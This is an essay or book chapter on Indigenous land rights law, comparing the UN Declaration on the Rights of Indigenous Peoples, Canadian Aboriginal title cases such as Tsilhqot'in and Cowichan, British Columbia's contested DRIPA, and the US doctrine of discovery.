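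The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, an advisory body, first met in 2002. In 2010 one of its members, the Onondaga lawyer Tonya Gonnella Frichner, presented a preliminary study that traced the doctrine of discovery from the papal bulls into *Johnson v M'Intosh* and later American law. The Forum made discovery the special theme of its 2012 session, explicitly tied it to the Declaration's article on redress, and called on states to repudiate the doctrine. A second study, by Edward John, a hereditary chief from British Columbia, followed in 2014 and concentrated on what redress would involve. The Forum can only make recommendations, so its work has mattered mainly by giving others an argument to use.

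### What the articles provide

Under Article 3, indigenous peoples have the right to self-determination and may "freely determine their political status". The General Assembly had used almost the same words for colonial peoples in 1960, and for the Sahrawi those words include the option of independence. Article 4 describes a narrower right to autonomy or self-government in a people's "internal and local affairs", and to ways of paying for it. Article 46 rules out any reading that would authorise action to "dismember or impair, totally or in part, the territorial integrity" of a state. A people such as the Wiradjuri can therefore rely on the Declaration to ask for self-government within Australia, but not for a separate state.

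The first paragraph of Article 26 gives Indigenous peoples a right to the lands and resources they have traditionally owned, occupied or used. The second gives them the right to own, develop and control the land they possess now, and the third requires states to recognise this land with due respect for the people's own system of tenure. The strongest and clearest rights therefore apply to land that a people still holds. But the first paragraph is broad enough to include land lost long ago, and it does not require, as the Australian rule does, that a people have kept up its laws without a substantial break.

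Article 28 covers land that others have taken, used or damaged without the Indigenous people's free, prior and informed consent. It sets no cut-off date and makes no exception for land that a government has since sold. If a state does not return the land, it should provide land of equal quality, size and legal status, or money or other suitable redress, unless the people agree to something else. A government could therefore comply with Article 28 without returning any land, provided that it compensated the people properly. This is still far more generous than Australia's rule, under which a state owes nothing for most land it granted before 31 October 1975.

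Under Article 32, governments must consult indigenous peoples in good faith, in order to obtain their consent, before approving a project that affects their land, especially a mine. Lawyers disagree about whether a people can then refuse. Article 10 forbids relocation without consent, and Article 29 requires governments to prevent hazardous materials from being stored on indigenous land without consent. The drafters could have written the same absolute rule for mines, but did not. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, denied that the Declaration created a general veto, but argued that the more seriously a project would affect a people, the stronger the presumption that it should not go ahead without their agreement. The dispute is still bitter. When Canada's justice minister rejected the word "veto" in June 2025, the Assembly of First Nations publicly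 corrected him in its *Statement by National Chief Cindy Woodhouse Nepinak on Recent Remarks* (2025).

Under the second paragraph of Article 46, a state may restrict any of these rights by law if the restriction is non-discriminatory and strictly necessary to protect other people's rights or to meet "the most compelling requirements" of a democratic society. A state could rely on this paragraph to protect a family whose house stands on land taken in 1860, but not to limit consultation merely because it is slow.

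### The four states that voted no

The UN General Assembly's record of the *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007) gives the vote as 143 to 4, with 11 abstentions. The four opponents were Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, all countries where British settlers and their successors had become the majority on indigenous land. All four objected to the consent provisions, but they had all endorsed the text within four years.

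| State | Objection it stressed in 2007 | Endorsement | Qualification attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Self-determination, and customary law overriding national law | April 2009 | Native title and land rights law stays as it is |
| New Zealand | Indigenous rights over land that other citizens lawfully own | April 2010 | Existing legal and constitutional arrangements set the limits |
| Canada | Land provisions broad enough to reopen settled treaties | November 2010 | Not binding, not customary law, no change to Canadian law |
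| United States | Unclear text, particularly on self-determination and land | December 2010 | Not binding, and consent means consultation, not necessarily agreement |

New Zealand's objection was the most concrete. Its delegate told the Assembly that Article 26 could apply to the entire country. A literal reading of the article's first paragraph supports this, because Māori once held the whole country. But Article 46 protects other people's rights, and Article 28 allows compensation instead of the return of land, which is close to what New Zealand was already doing in its treaty settlements.

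Each government endorsed the Declaration with these qualifications, on the understanding that it had to change little or nothing. In 2016, Canada's minister for indigenous affairs went further and announced support "without qualification".

### Whether any of it binds

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a people cannot sue a government simply for breaching the Declaration. Parts of it may still bind states as customary international law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. In 2008 Anaya described the Declaration as an "authoritative common understanding" of what existing human rights required for indigenous peoples. In 2012 the International Law Association, a learned society, concluded that the Declaration as a whole was not customary law but that states had customary obligations on several of its main subjects,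 including land and redress.

It is hard to argue that Article 28 is customary law because, although most states voted for it, few behave as if the law required them to return or replace what they took. The argument is stronger for land that a people still occupies, because courts in many countries now protect it. In October 2007, five weeks after the vote, the chief justice of Belize held that two Maya villages owned their land under their own customs. He relied on Belize's constitution and cited Article 26 in support, noting that Belize had voted for the Declaration. Judges usually cite the Declaration this way, to help interpret a law that already binds the government.

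### The Canadian statutes

British Columbia's legislature unanimously passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act in November 2019. Section 3 requires the government to take "all measures necessary" to make provincial law consistent with the UN Declaration, in consultation and cooperation with indigenous peoples. Colonial governments had signed treaties covering only small parts of the province, and Judith Sayers, president of the Nuu-chah-nulth Tribal Council, argues that officials still presume the Crown owns everything until a court rules otherwise (Sayers (2026), in *Elbows Up for Indigenous Rights*).

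The Act also allows the province to sign agreements that share decisions with an indigenous government or make its consent a legal requirement. The Tahltan, in the north-west, signed the first consent agreement in 2022, for the environmental assessment of a gold and silver mine at Eskay Creek. Such an agreement gives a people the power to refuse only the projects it covers, and the province can choose not to sign one.

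In 2021 Canada's parliament passed a similar law for federal statutes. The preamble to the *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act* (Justice Canada, 2021) repeats the UN's condemnation of doctrines of superiority and adds the words "including the doctrines of discovery and terra nullius", which the UN text does not name. This is an unusually direct rejection by a national legislature. But a preamble only helps judges interpret the sections that follow, and none of those sections transfers land or cancels a title.

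### The *Gitxaala* ruling

The first serious test of the provincial Act concerned mining claims. For C$25 a person could become a "free miner" in British Columbia and register a claim on Crown land online, and the system did not notify the First Nation whose territory it was. *UNDRIP* (2025), by the Gitxaała Nation's lawyers, Ng Ariss Fong, traces the case to claims on Banks Island, off the north coast. The Ehattesaht First Nation of Vancouver Island, which joined the case, counted 123 registered claims in the core of its territory, according to Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear case that tests UNDRIP legislation* (2026).

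Justice Alan Ross ruled in 2023 that the system breached the Crown's constitutional duty to consult, and gave the province eighteen months to fix it. He rejected the arguments based on the Declaration because he found that the Act had not made it part of provincial law that courts could enforce. The province did not appeal the ruling on the duty to consult. In March 2025 it began notifying First Nations of proposed claims and letting an official refuse or modify them. The First Nations Leadership Council thought this fell well short of the Declaration. The two First Nations appealed the ruling on the Declaration.

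On 5 December 2025 the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled for them by two votes to one. A 2021 amendment to the province's Interpretation Act requires courts to construe every statute "as being consistent with the Declaration". The majority treated this as a presumption, so judges prefer a reading that fits the Declaration unless the statute rules it out. Young Anderson's *British Columbia Court of Appeal finds UNDRIP Applicable to Law in BC* (2025) describes the Declaration as part of provincial law "as an interpretive aid". The majority also held that section 3 creates a legal duty, so judges can declare that a statute conflicts with the Declaration. It found that the mineral claims system conflicted with Article 32, and that the government had to work with indigenous peoples to remove the inconsistency.

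The practical gain for First Nations was smaller than the reaction suggests. They had already won notice of new mining claims in the 2023 constitutional ruling. The Declaration gave judges a standard for assessing the rest of provincial law and gave First Nations a right to take part in rewriting that law. It did not give the Gitxaała title to Banks Island or a veto over mining there.

### The campaign to repeal the Act

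Premier David Eby, of the centre-left New Democrats, responded that elected representatives had to stay in control of the process. He had introduced the 2021 amendment as attorney general. Global News' *B.C. considering changes to weaken DRIPA* reported from confidential documents that in March 2026 his government circulated draft changes, which would have replaced the duty to take "all measures" with "ongoing processes" for selected laws. On 1 April Eby said that amending the law was "non-negotiable". The next day he proposed suspending its main sections for three years instead. Narcity's *Eby called changes to Indigenous law 'non-negotiable,' but series of backdowns ensued* follows his retreat over the next three weeks. First Nations leaders accused him of betrayal, and he had a majority of only one seat. By 19 April he had given up on passing the suspension that session.

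The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in May to hear the province's appeal, but Eby called an early election before the hearing. Both main parties spoke against the Act during the campaign, according to *B.C.'s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue* (Waters, 2026). The Conservatives promised outright repeal and won a large majority on 24 October. *Next premier pledges to work with First Nations* (Ha-Shilth-Sa, 2026) reports that their platform listed repeal under protecting private property, and links it to public alarm over an August 2025 Aboriginal title ruling for the Cowichan Tribes.

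In November the new premier, Lorne Doerkson, ordered his attorney general, Caroline Elliott, to repeal both the Act and the interpretation rule. Western Standard's *Doerkson orders sweeping reversal of NDP policies in B.C. cabinet mandate letters* reports that she must also set up a transition that respects the province's constitutional duties to First Nations. On 2 December she asked the Supreme Court of Canada to delay the appeal until after the spring 2027 session, arguing that repeal would make nearly all of the appeal moot (Fraser Valley News Network's *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off* (2026)). The hearing had been scheduled for 19 and 20 January, according to Rebel News' *Doerkson orders DRIPA repeal in new attorney general's mandate*.

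Elliott may be claiming too much. Ng Ariss Fong, the Gitxaała's lawyers, point out in *Gitxaala v. British Columbia (Chief Gold Commissioner), 2025 BCCA 430* (2025) that the majority also relied on Canada's national commitment to the Declaration, which a province cannot repeal. But the enforceable duty to bring provincial statutes into line with the Declaration comes from section 3, and would end if that section were repealed.

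### Australia's inquiry

Australia has no equivalent statute. A parliamentary committee took up the question in 2022 and held seven public hearings before the referendum on the Voice, a proposed body that could only give advice. Voters rejected the Voice, and the committee's report, published soon afterward, recommended a national action plan and a change in the law so that parliament would check new bills against the Declaration. Members would have to note any conflict but could still pass the bill. British Columbia's law had gone much further.

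### Whether Article 28 has returned any land

No court appears to have ordered a government to return land based on Article 28 alone. In Belize, the chief justice protected land that the villagers still occupied. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights came closer to restitution in 2010, when it recommended that Kenya return the land around Lake Bogoria from which it had evicted the Endorois in the 1970s. The commission cited the Declaration but based its finding on the African Charter, a treaty Kenya had ratified. More than a decade later, Kenya had still not returned the land.

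The Declaration has been more effective in helping Indigenous peoples recover objects than land. In 2023 a Swedish state museum returned a ceremonial deer head to the Yaqui people of Mexico, after UN experts mediated under the articles on cultural and religious property. The museum held the object and could hand it over. Land is harder to return because it usually has new owners or a mine on it, and no UN body can force them to leave.

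Article 28 may have strengthened the bargaining position of peoples who negotiated settlements. That kind of influence is real but very hard to measure, because governments seldom give a single reason for returning land. It would be wrong to credit the Declaration with every return since 2007.

### Too weak or too strong

Charmaine White Face, a Lakota writer, compared the successive drafts in *Indigenous Nations' Rights in the Balance* (2013) and argued that governments had removed much of what indigenous delegates had put in. The changes to restitution and consent support her argument. Defenders of the compromise answer that a stronger text would have won as little support as the 1989 treaty, which only about two dozen states have ratified. They are probably right, but the value of the votes is open to question because governments could endorse the text without changing their land law.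 The best evidence so far that the votes mattered is *Gitxaala*, which showed that judges could apply the declaration, though it was not binding in 2007, once a legislature had adopted it.

In *BC Conservatives face a rough ride repealing DRIPA*, Paul Forseth, a former Canadian member of parliament, writes that he thinks legislators did not understand what they were adopting. He recalls the minister's assurance in 2019 that the bill was not "designed to have our laws struck down". The Court of Appeal later declared the mining law inconsistent with the Declaration and left it to the government to put right. Forseth wrongly claims that the court struck the law down. He has a better argument when he writes that Eby could not explain why the government had passed the Act without meaning what it says, but that is a reason to blame the legislators and hardly the judges. The legislature can repeal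 the Act, so elected representatives never lost control of it.

Other opponents object that the Declaration gives indigenous peoples special rights. Sayers replies that it states minimum human rights and that collective rights belong to peoples who governed themselves before the Crown arrived. Her second point is stronger because it explains why the rights differ. Ranchers, for example, have no right to be consulted as a nation because they were not a nation whose country a government took.

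Business lawyers worry more about delay than about principle. McCarthy Tétrault's *B.C. Court of Appeal finds mineral tenure regime inconsistent with UNDRIP* warns that the ruling may give opponents a new basis for challenging project approvals. The warning is sound, but repeal would remove only part of the risk, since Elliott accepts that the constitutional duty to consult would remain. Depner (2026), in *First Nations leader says he's open to talks with Doerkson*, reports that Robert Phillips of the First Nations Summit predicts "dire" consequences if the repeal goes through. Without the Act, First Nations could still go to court, and could return to claiming title to the land itself.

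## Canada: Aboriginal title against land already granted to others

In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court declared for the first time that an indigenous people held Aboriginal title to a particular area of land. The people were the Tsilhqot'in, a nation of about 3,000 in the mountains of central British Columbia. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote for all eight judges that terra nullius "never applied in Canada". She cited the Royal Proclamation of 1763, in which George III reserved land for the Indian nations and allowed only the Crown to buy it from them.

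The Anishinaabe legal scholar John Borrows (2014), in *Aboriginal Title in Tsilhqot'in v. British Columbia*, replies that the doctrine is "very much alive and well in Canada". In the same paragraph of her judgment, McLachlin held that the Crown acquired underlying title to all the land in the province when it asserted sovereignty. Borrows finds no explanation in the judgment for why the Crown, rather than the Tsilhqot'in, should hold that title. Because the Tsilhqot'in owned the land and had never given it up, he thinks the judges must have assumed that, at some deeper level, it was legally vacant.

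McLachlin is right that the phrase itself has little history in Canada. Sarah Pike writes in The Advocate, a British Columbia lawyers' magazine, that it first appeared in a Canadian judgment a year after *Mabo*. But officials in British Columbia often behaved as if the land had no owner. In 1867 Joseph Trutch, who ran the colony's land office, wrote that the Indians had no right to the lands they claimed. Judges have also disagreed about whether the Proclamation of 1763 applied as far west as British Columbia.

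Borrows's objection is right about how the Crown got its title. Canadian courts date British sovereignty over the mainland of British Columbia to 1846, when Britain and the United States agreed on a border. No First Nation signed that treaty. An agreement about which of two outside powers could have the land became the basis for the Crown's title against the people living there, much as under the doctrine of discovery.

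Borrows also lists three practical consequences. Governments can infringe Aboriginal title, but its holders cannot infringe the Crown's interests. A First Nation has to prove its title, but the Crown does not have to prove its own. And provincial laws apply on the land, although the Proclamation had put a more distant government between First Nations and local settlers. The power to infringe is weak evidence by itself that the law treats the land as unowned, since a government can also take a freehold farm for a road. The burden of proof is much harder to defend. The Tsilhqot'in trial lasted 339 days, and the case reportedly cost over C$40 million, mostly in public money that later claimants could not count on.

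### From *Calder* to *Delgamuukw*

In 1888 the Privy Council said that Indian land rights in Canada depended on the sovereign's goodwill. British Columbia did not recognise even these limited rights, and it granted land across most of the province without first making treaties. From 1927 to 1951 a federal law made it an offence to raise money for an Indian land claim without the government's permission, so few nations could hire a lawyer.

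In the 1960s the Nisga'a of north-west British Columbia, led by Frank Calder, sued the province. In *Calder v British Columbia* (1973), six of the seven Supreme Court judges accepted that Aboriginal title could exist in Canadian law without a grant from the Crown. Three of them thought colonial land laws had extinguished it, and three thought it survived. The seventh judge dismissed the claim because the Nisga'a had not obtained permission to sue the province. The Nisga'a lost, but the federal government resumed the treaty negotiations it had abandoned in the 1920s. Under a treaty that took effect in 2000, the Nisga'a received about 2,000 square kilometres, less than a tenth of their traditional territory, along with roughly C$190 million and the power to make their own laws on many subjects.

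Section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982 "recognized and affirmed" existing Aboriginal rights. The prime minister and most of the provincial premiers had dropped this protection from the draft in November 1981 but restored it after indigenous protests. In *R v Sparrow* (1990), the Supreme Court held that section 35 protects every Aboriginal right not extinguished before 17 April 1982, and that governments must justify any interference with these rights. Native title in Australia has no such constitutional protection.

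In *Delgamuukw v British Columbia* (1997), Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs claimed some 58,000 square kilometres. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had given too little weight to their oral histories. The new trial never took place, so the chiefs recovered no land. The Court also defined Aboriginal title, explained how to prove it, and held that British Columbia has had no power to extinguish it since joining Canada in 1871. After *Delgamuukw*, it was doubtful that a freehold grant by a Canadian province could permanently end Aboriginal title, as one does in Australia under *Fejo*.

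### How a nation proves its title

A First Nation must show that its occupation of the land was sufficient and exclusive when the Crown asserted sovereignty. If it relies on its present occupation as evidence, it must also show continuity between then and now.

The Tsilhqot'in case mostly concerned whether the Tsilhqot'in had occupied the land sufficiently to hold title. They were semi-nomadic and numbered about 400 in 1846. The British Columbia Court of Appeal held that they had to prove intensive use of definite tracts, which would have given them title to small areas within a large territory where they could only hunt, trap and gather. McLachlin rejected this test. At common law, a person who lives in a house also possesses the surrounding land that he uses and controls, and she thought a court should assess a hunting people's possession with the same regard for how they lived. The land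 was harsh and could support only 100 to 1,000 people, so a population of 400 was no evidence that they had left it unoccupied. Regular use for hunting and fishing was enough if it showed other people that the land belonged to the group.

Exclusive occupation means the group intended to control the land and was able to. The Tsilhqot'in had driven off intruders and required outsiders to ask permission to cross their land. The presence of other groups does not necessarily defeat a claim, particularly if they had permission, because granting permission is evidence of control.

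Canadian law requires much less proof of continuity than Australian law. A Canadian claimant does not need to show an unbroken chain of customs, and continuity matters only when the claimant uses present occupation to prove past occupation. The Yorta Yorta lost in Australia because the judges found that their traditional law had lapsed in the nineteenth century. A Canadian judge would have asked what land their ancestors controlled when Britain claimed sovereignty, and the answer would not have changed if settlers later drove them off that land.

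### What the title includes, and when a government can override it

Holders of Aboriginal title decide how to use the land, and they keep the profits. They can build a hotel or run a sawmill, since the title isn't limited to the ways their ancestors used the land. Under *Delgamuukw*, the title also includes minerals. They can sell the land only to the Crown, and they cannot use it in a way that would deprive later generations of its benefit.

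If a province wants to flood part of the land for a dam, it needs the title holders' consent. If they refuse, it has to justify the dam in court. It must have consulted them first, and it must show that the dam serves a compelling and substantial public purpose, that the flooding is necessary for that purpose and covers no more land than it has to, and that the harm to the holders does not outweigh the benefit. Even then, it cannot substantially deprive future generations of the land.

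In *Delgamuukw*, the judges listed a broad range of purposes that might justify infringing Aboriginal title, including mining, forestry, hydroelectric power and "the settlement of foreign populations". Settlement is a strange inclusion, since it was the main reason the first peoples of British Columbia lost their land. In 2014, McLachlin narrowed the test somewhat by requiring that the purpose also further reconciliation, from the Aboriginal perspective as well as the public's.

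These protections apply in full only after a court or an agreement has confirmed the title. Until then, a government must consult the nation and perhaps accommodate it. How much it must do depends on the strength of the claim and the potential harm. The province can keep issuing logging licences during a lawsuit that lasts decades, but it may have to cancel a project if the nation proves its title.

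### Keeping private land out of court

For a long time, First Nations avoided asking courts for private land. The Nisga'a ignored the few private grants in their territory when they brought *Calder*, and the Tsilhqot'in dropped private and submerged land from their claim before they reached the Supreme Court. Borrows (2015), in *Aboriginal Title and Private Property*, calls the Tsilhqot'in's choice "politically astute".

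The issue arose within months of the *Tsilhqot'in* judgment. Barry Slawsky, an Edmonton businessman, was building a retirement home on Grace Islet, a tiny island off Salt Spring Island that he had bought in 1990. Archaeologists had identified fifteen stone burial cairns there, and his permit allowed him to encase them in the foundations. In November 2014 the Cowichan Tribes, a First Nation on Vancouver Island, sent the province a draft lawsuit claiming Aboriginal title to the islet. Their chief called the case "completely exceptional" and said First Nations had never been after private land.

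The province bought Slawsky out the following February for C$5.45 million, of which C$850,000 was for the land and the rest for his costs and losses. It gave the islet to the Nature Conservancy of Canada and paid the First Nations nothing. Borrows points out that the province cannot afford to settle every dispute this way.

### The Cowichan ruling

The Cowichan Tribes were already suing over a much larger site. Their ancestors crossed from Vancouver Island each summer to fish from Tl'uqtinus, a village on the Fraser River in what is now Richmond, a suburb of Vancouver. Seaman, in *The Cowichan decision confirms Aboriginal title in an urban area*, reports that the Tribes claimed about 1,846 acres and that the trial took 513 days, probably a Canadian record.

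OKT Law's *The Historic Cowichan Decision* explains that colonial policy had excluded indigenous land from sale to settlers, but officials sold the village anyway. Richard Moody, then in charge of the colony's land, bought some of it for himself. Part of the site now holds large warehouses, including the Canadian Tire and Coca-Cola distribution centres pictured in the Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (2026).

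On 7 August 2025 Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court, the province's trial court, declared that the Cowichan had Aboriginal title to part of the land. Wikipedia's *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada* gives the area as about 732 acres (three square kilometres). She held that the Crown's freehold grants there unjustifiably infringed Cowichan title. She also declared the titles of Canada and the City of Richmond "defective and invalid", except for some federal land used for an airport fuel project. She suspended this declaration of invalidity for eighteen months so that the governments and the Cowichan could make arrangements.

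Young made no declaration about private owners' titles because the Cowichan had not asked for one. JFK Law's *Landmark Decision in Cowichan Tribes Case* says they chose not to seek private land "at this time". Young held that the province has a duty to negotiate in good faith with the Cowichan to reconcile the private titles with Cowichan title. The private owners kept their land, but the Cowichan also held title to it, which Young called the "senior interest".

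The governments argued that British Columbia's Land Title Act makes registered ownership conclusive, that the claim came too late, and that a buyer who pays in good faith without knowing of an older right takes the land free of it. Young rejected all three defences. She held that the provisions protecting registered owners do not apply against Aboriginal title, which the constitution protects.

Young's reasoning about how the two titles fit together is less convincing. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Aboriginal Title Litigation*, she reasoned that because Aboriginal title can coexist with Crown title, and freehold derives from Crown title, freehold can also coexist with Aboriginal title. But the Crown's underlying title can coexist with Aboriginal title because it includes no right to live on the land or keep others off it. Freehold and Aboriginal title both include those rights,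 so even if the titles can overlap on paper, their holders cannot both decide who occupies a warehouse on the land. The ruling leaves that conflict to negotiation.

### Owners who were not at the trial

No private owner took part in the trial. In 2017 the federal government asked the court to make the Cowichan formally notify the owners, but a judge refused because the Cowichan weren't trying to invalidate anyone's freehold. The judge added that the governments were free to tell the owners informally.

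Montrose, a property company and the largest private landowner in the area, applied in 2026 to reopen the case. It complained that it could no longer confirm clear title to its land and had lost business. The court refused in late June. Mondaq's *B.C. Court Dismisses Private Landowner's Application To Reopen Trial Declaring Aboriginal Title* reports that Montrose had known of the claim since at least 2016, and that most of what it wanted to argue had already come up at trial. The judge thought reopening the case would encourage landowners to wait for a judgment and join a case only if they disliked the result.

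That answer is fair to a large company with lawyers, but less fair to a homeowner who had never heard of the case. The 2017 ruling now looks like a mistake, because a declaration of title affects owners even if nobody tries to evict them. The governments share the blame, since they could have written to every owner years earlier.

Every party to the trial has appealed. The governments want the claim dismissed, while the Cowichan want title to the rest of the land. The appeal had stalled while Montrose's application was pending, and the June ruling brought it closer to a hearing. The suspension would end in February 2027 unless a court extended it.

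### The opposite answer in New Brunswick

The Wolastoqey Nation claims Aboriginal title to more than half of New Brunswick, where its ancestors signed treaties of peace and friendship with the British but never ceded land. It originally sued the governments and several companies, including J.D. Irving, a large forestry business. In 2024 a judge removed the companies from the lawsuit but left their land in the claim.

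In December 2025 the New Brunswick Court of Appeal held that no court could declare Aboriginal title over privately owned land. It wrote that such a declaration would "sound the death knell of reconciliation" with the interests of other Canadians. It still allowed the Wolastoqey to seek compensation from the Crown for the loss of this land. The judges ruled before any trial, on what the Wolastoqey could claim, whereas Young ruled after hearing years of evidence.

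The Wolastoqey asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, and the Court refused on 28 May 2026. The headline of CityNews' *Aboriginal title can't apply to private land, Supreme Court of Canada decides* (2026) is wrong, because a refusal does not mean that the Court agrees with the lower court's judgment. The Court hears only a small share of the cases brought to it and customarily gives no reasons for refusing one. The New Brunswick ruling binds courts in that province, but in British Columbia lawyers can only cite it as an argument. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, thought the refusal gave her province "a clear path" in the Cowichan appeal. She can fairly rely on the New Brunswick judges' reasoning, but the refusal does not strengthen it.

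### Nuchatlaht

An Indigenous nation can win Aboriginal title faster if it leaves private land out of its claim. The Nuchatlaht, from the west coast of Vancouver Island, claimed 201 square kilometres of Nootka Island. According to Mondaq's *Aboriginal Title And Evidence Of Past Use*, they excluded private land, federal land and areas that other nations also claimed. They relied mainly on historical records, archaeology and old trees from which people had stripped bark or planks, and the trial took only about fifty days.

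The trial judge found title to 11.33 square kilometres, mostly below 100 metres in elevation, but on 2 April 2026 the British Columbia Court of Appeal declared title to the entire claim area. Mondaq's *Third Time's The Charm* reports that the appeal court found no evidence for a boundary at 100 metres and thought the trial judge had returned to the narrow, site-by-site test that the Supreme Court rejected in 2014. The province's forestry and parks statutes no longer apply to the land, part of which had been a provincial park.

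This approach works on a thinly settled coast where the Crown still holds nearly all the land, but it does not help a nation whose main village site is now a suburb.

### Whether correction may disturb present owners

The case for protecting the owners is that they took nothing from the Cowichan. They bought land that a government had granted and registered, and that government promised them the register was reliable. Land is most Canadians' main source of wealth, and they borrow against it, so an owner can suffer a loss without having to move if a lender doubts the title. The Crown, which did the wrong, can compensate the First Nation and spread the cost over all taxpayers, while a ruling on title puts the cost on the parcel's current owner. Public alarm over the Cowichan ruling also added to the pressure to repeal British Columbia's Declaration Act. If it is repealed, other First Nations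 may lose more from the ruling than the Cowichan gain.

On the other side, if a private grant always defeats Aboriginal title, governments can defeat a claim by selling the land. The nations that lost the most valuable land would then recover the least, because settlers wanted that land first. The law also favours the First Nations more than many owners realise. Canada's constitution protects Aboriginal rights but, as Borrows notes, not private property. The guarantee that registered title is conclusive comes from a provincial statute, and a province cannot give away constitutionally protected rights by statute. It is also unreasonable to blame claimants for suing late, because federal law had stopped them from raising money to sue. Finally, compensation would let a warehouse owner buy another warehouse, but it could not replace Tl'uqtinus for the Cowichan.

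Much of this conflict is about who should pay, and the government should, whichever side holds the title. A province could leave owners where they are, compensate them for any loss in value, and buy land for the First Nation from willing sellers. But a nation probably needs a declaration over private land to get such a settlement. British Columbia bought Grace Islet only after the Cowichan threatened to sue for title, and under the New Brunswick rule a nation could threaten only a claim for money. Young's ruling is therefore better than New Brunswick's, but only if the province protects the owners while it negotiates. Otherwise they bear the uncertainty of a dispute between the province and the nation.

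There are signs that First Nations would accept such terms. Powless (2026), in *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*, reports that the Cowichan are not claiming private land. In a talk that Borrows attended, Roger William, the Tsilhqot'in chief who brought the 2014 case, said his people wanted private owners to stay, but to hold their land by an Aboriginal grant instead of a Crown grant. In 2024 British Columbia signed an agreement recognising Haida title to all of Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off the north coast, and the Haida consented in it to existing freeholds. That was easier than it would be in Richmond, because very little of Haida Gwaii is privately owned.

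### What First Nations have recovered

The contested lawsuits have returned little land. Swain and Baillie (2015), in *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia*, put the Tsilhqot'in title area at 1,759 square kilometres. The Nuchatlaht land brings the total to 1,960 square kilometres, about 0.2 per cent of British Columbia. The Cowichan ruling would add three square kilometres, some of which private owners still occupy. The Haida agreement covers about 10,000 square kilometres, roughly five times the total from these judgments. The Haida had a title lawsuit pending when they negotiated it, so the courts deserve some of the credit.

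Indigenous nations in Canada have stronger rights over the land they do win than native title holders have in Australia. Their title is close to ownership and includes the minerals, whereas most Australian native title is a right to share the land with a leaseholder.

Aboriginal title gives its holders less authority to govern the land than to manage it as owners. Provincial laws still apply to the land, within constitutional limits. When the Supreme Court confirmed Tsilhqot'in title, British Columbia's Forest Act stopped applying because the timber no longer belonged to the Crown, but Chief Justice McLachlin noted that the legislature could amend the Act to cover timber on title land. A nation that wants broad power to make laws has to negotiate for it, as the Nisga'a did.

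The Tsilhqot'in, Cowichan and Nuchatlaht judgments declare rights but award no compensation for past use of the land. The Tsilhqot'in, for example, received none for the years when British Columbia treated their forests as its own.

First Nations' greatest gain has been more power to refuse development. In Australia, the Yindjibarndi could not stop a mine on land where a court later recognised their exclusive title. In Canada, a government that wants a mine on confirmed title land must get the title holders' consent or persuade a judge that the mine is justified. A nation that has won in court can also bargain from a stronger position outside its title land. The Tsilhqot'in spent many years opposing a gold and copper mine that the company Taseko planned beside Teztan Biny, a lake just beyond their title area. In June 2025 British Columbia agreed to pay Taseko C$75 million, and Taseko put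 a 22.5 per cent stake in the deposit into a trust for the Tsilhqot'in. The province and the company accepted that no mine would go ahead there without Tsilhqot'in consent.

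## The United States: discovery still cited as law

American courts have never rejected the doctrine of discovery. In 2005, thirteen years after *Mabo*, the Supreme Court cited it to explain how title to Indian land had passed to Europeans. Yet American tribes have far more power to govern themselves than native title holders in Australia, and Congress has paid them for land and returned some of it. The United States is therefore a good test of whether restoration depends more on rejecting the doctrine or on treaties, statutes and money.

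The doctrine entered American law in *Johnson v M'Intosh* (1823), a land dispute in which no Indian nation took part. Speculators had bought land directly from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in the 1770s, and William M'Intosh later bought land in the same region from the federal government. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for M'Intosh. He reasoned that discovery had given Britain, and after it the United States, title to the land and the exclusive right to end the Indians' occupancy "either by purchase or by conquest". The nations therefore could not give a private buyer a title that American courts would recognise.

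In *Worcester v Georgia* (1832), Marshall described discovery more narrowly, as an exclusive right to buy from Indians willing to sell, but later judges mostly relied on his 1823 version in *Johnson*. Robert Miller, a law professor and a citizen of the Eastern Shawnee Tribe, says in ASU News' *Repudiation without reparations* that *Johnson* is still the law in the United States. He adds that judges in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the Privy Council have cited it scores of times.

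### Taking land without payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that this protection does not cover Indian title unless Congress has recognised it.

The Tee-Hit-Tons were a Tlingit clan of about 65 people in south-east Alaska. They claimed more than 350,000 acres in and near a national forest. In 1947 Congress authorised the government to sell timber there "notwithstanding any claim of possessory rights", and in 1951 the government sold all the marketable timber on the clan's land to a private company. The Tee-Hit-Tons asked for compensation.

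Justice Stanley Reed held that the government must pay for taking a tribe's land if a treaty or statute has promised the tribe permanent possession. Without such a promise, he wrote, the tribe's occupancy "is not a property right", and the government can end it without paying. He traced this rule to *Johnson*, but Marshall had not decided there whether Indians were owed compensation, because the case was a dispute between two sets of buyers.

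The clan argued that the rule should not apply to it, because the Tlingit had a developed system of property and Russia, which ruled Alaska until 1867, had never interfered with their land. The clan's chief, the only witness, testified that any member could use any part of the land and that nobody could trespass on it while that member was using it. Reed concluded that this was more like a claim of sovereignty than of ownership. He placed the clan in a "hunting and fishing stage of civilization", the kind of ranking that Brennan refused to make in *Mabo*.

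Reed also had to distinguish the case from a 1909 decision in which the Court had recognised a Filipino farmer's ownership of his family's land, although he had no title document from Spain. He said that the farmer's grandfather had fenced the land, and that Congress had promised to administer the Philippines for the benefit of their inhabitants, whereas the main purpose of white people in America had been to occupy the land. The Privy Council had reasoned in much the same way about Southern Rhodesia in 1919. Reed's explanation is candid, but it gives people the least protection where settlers most want their land.

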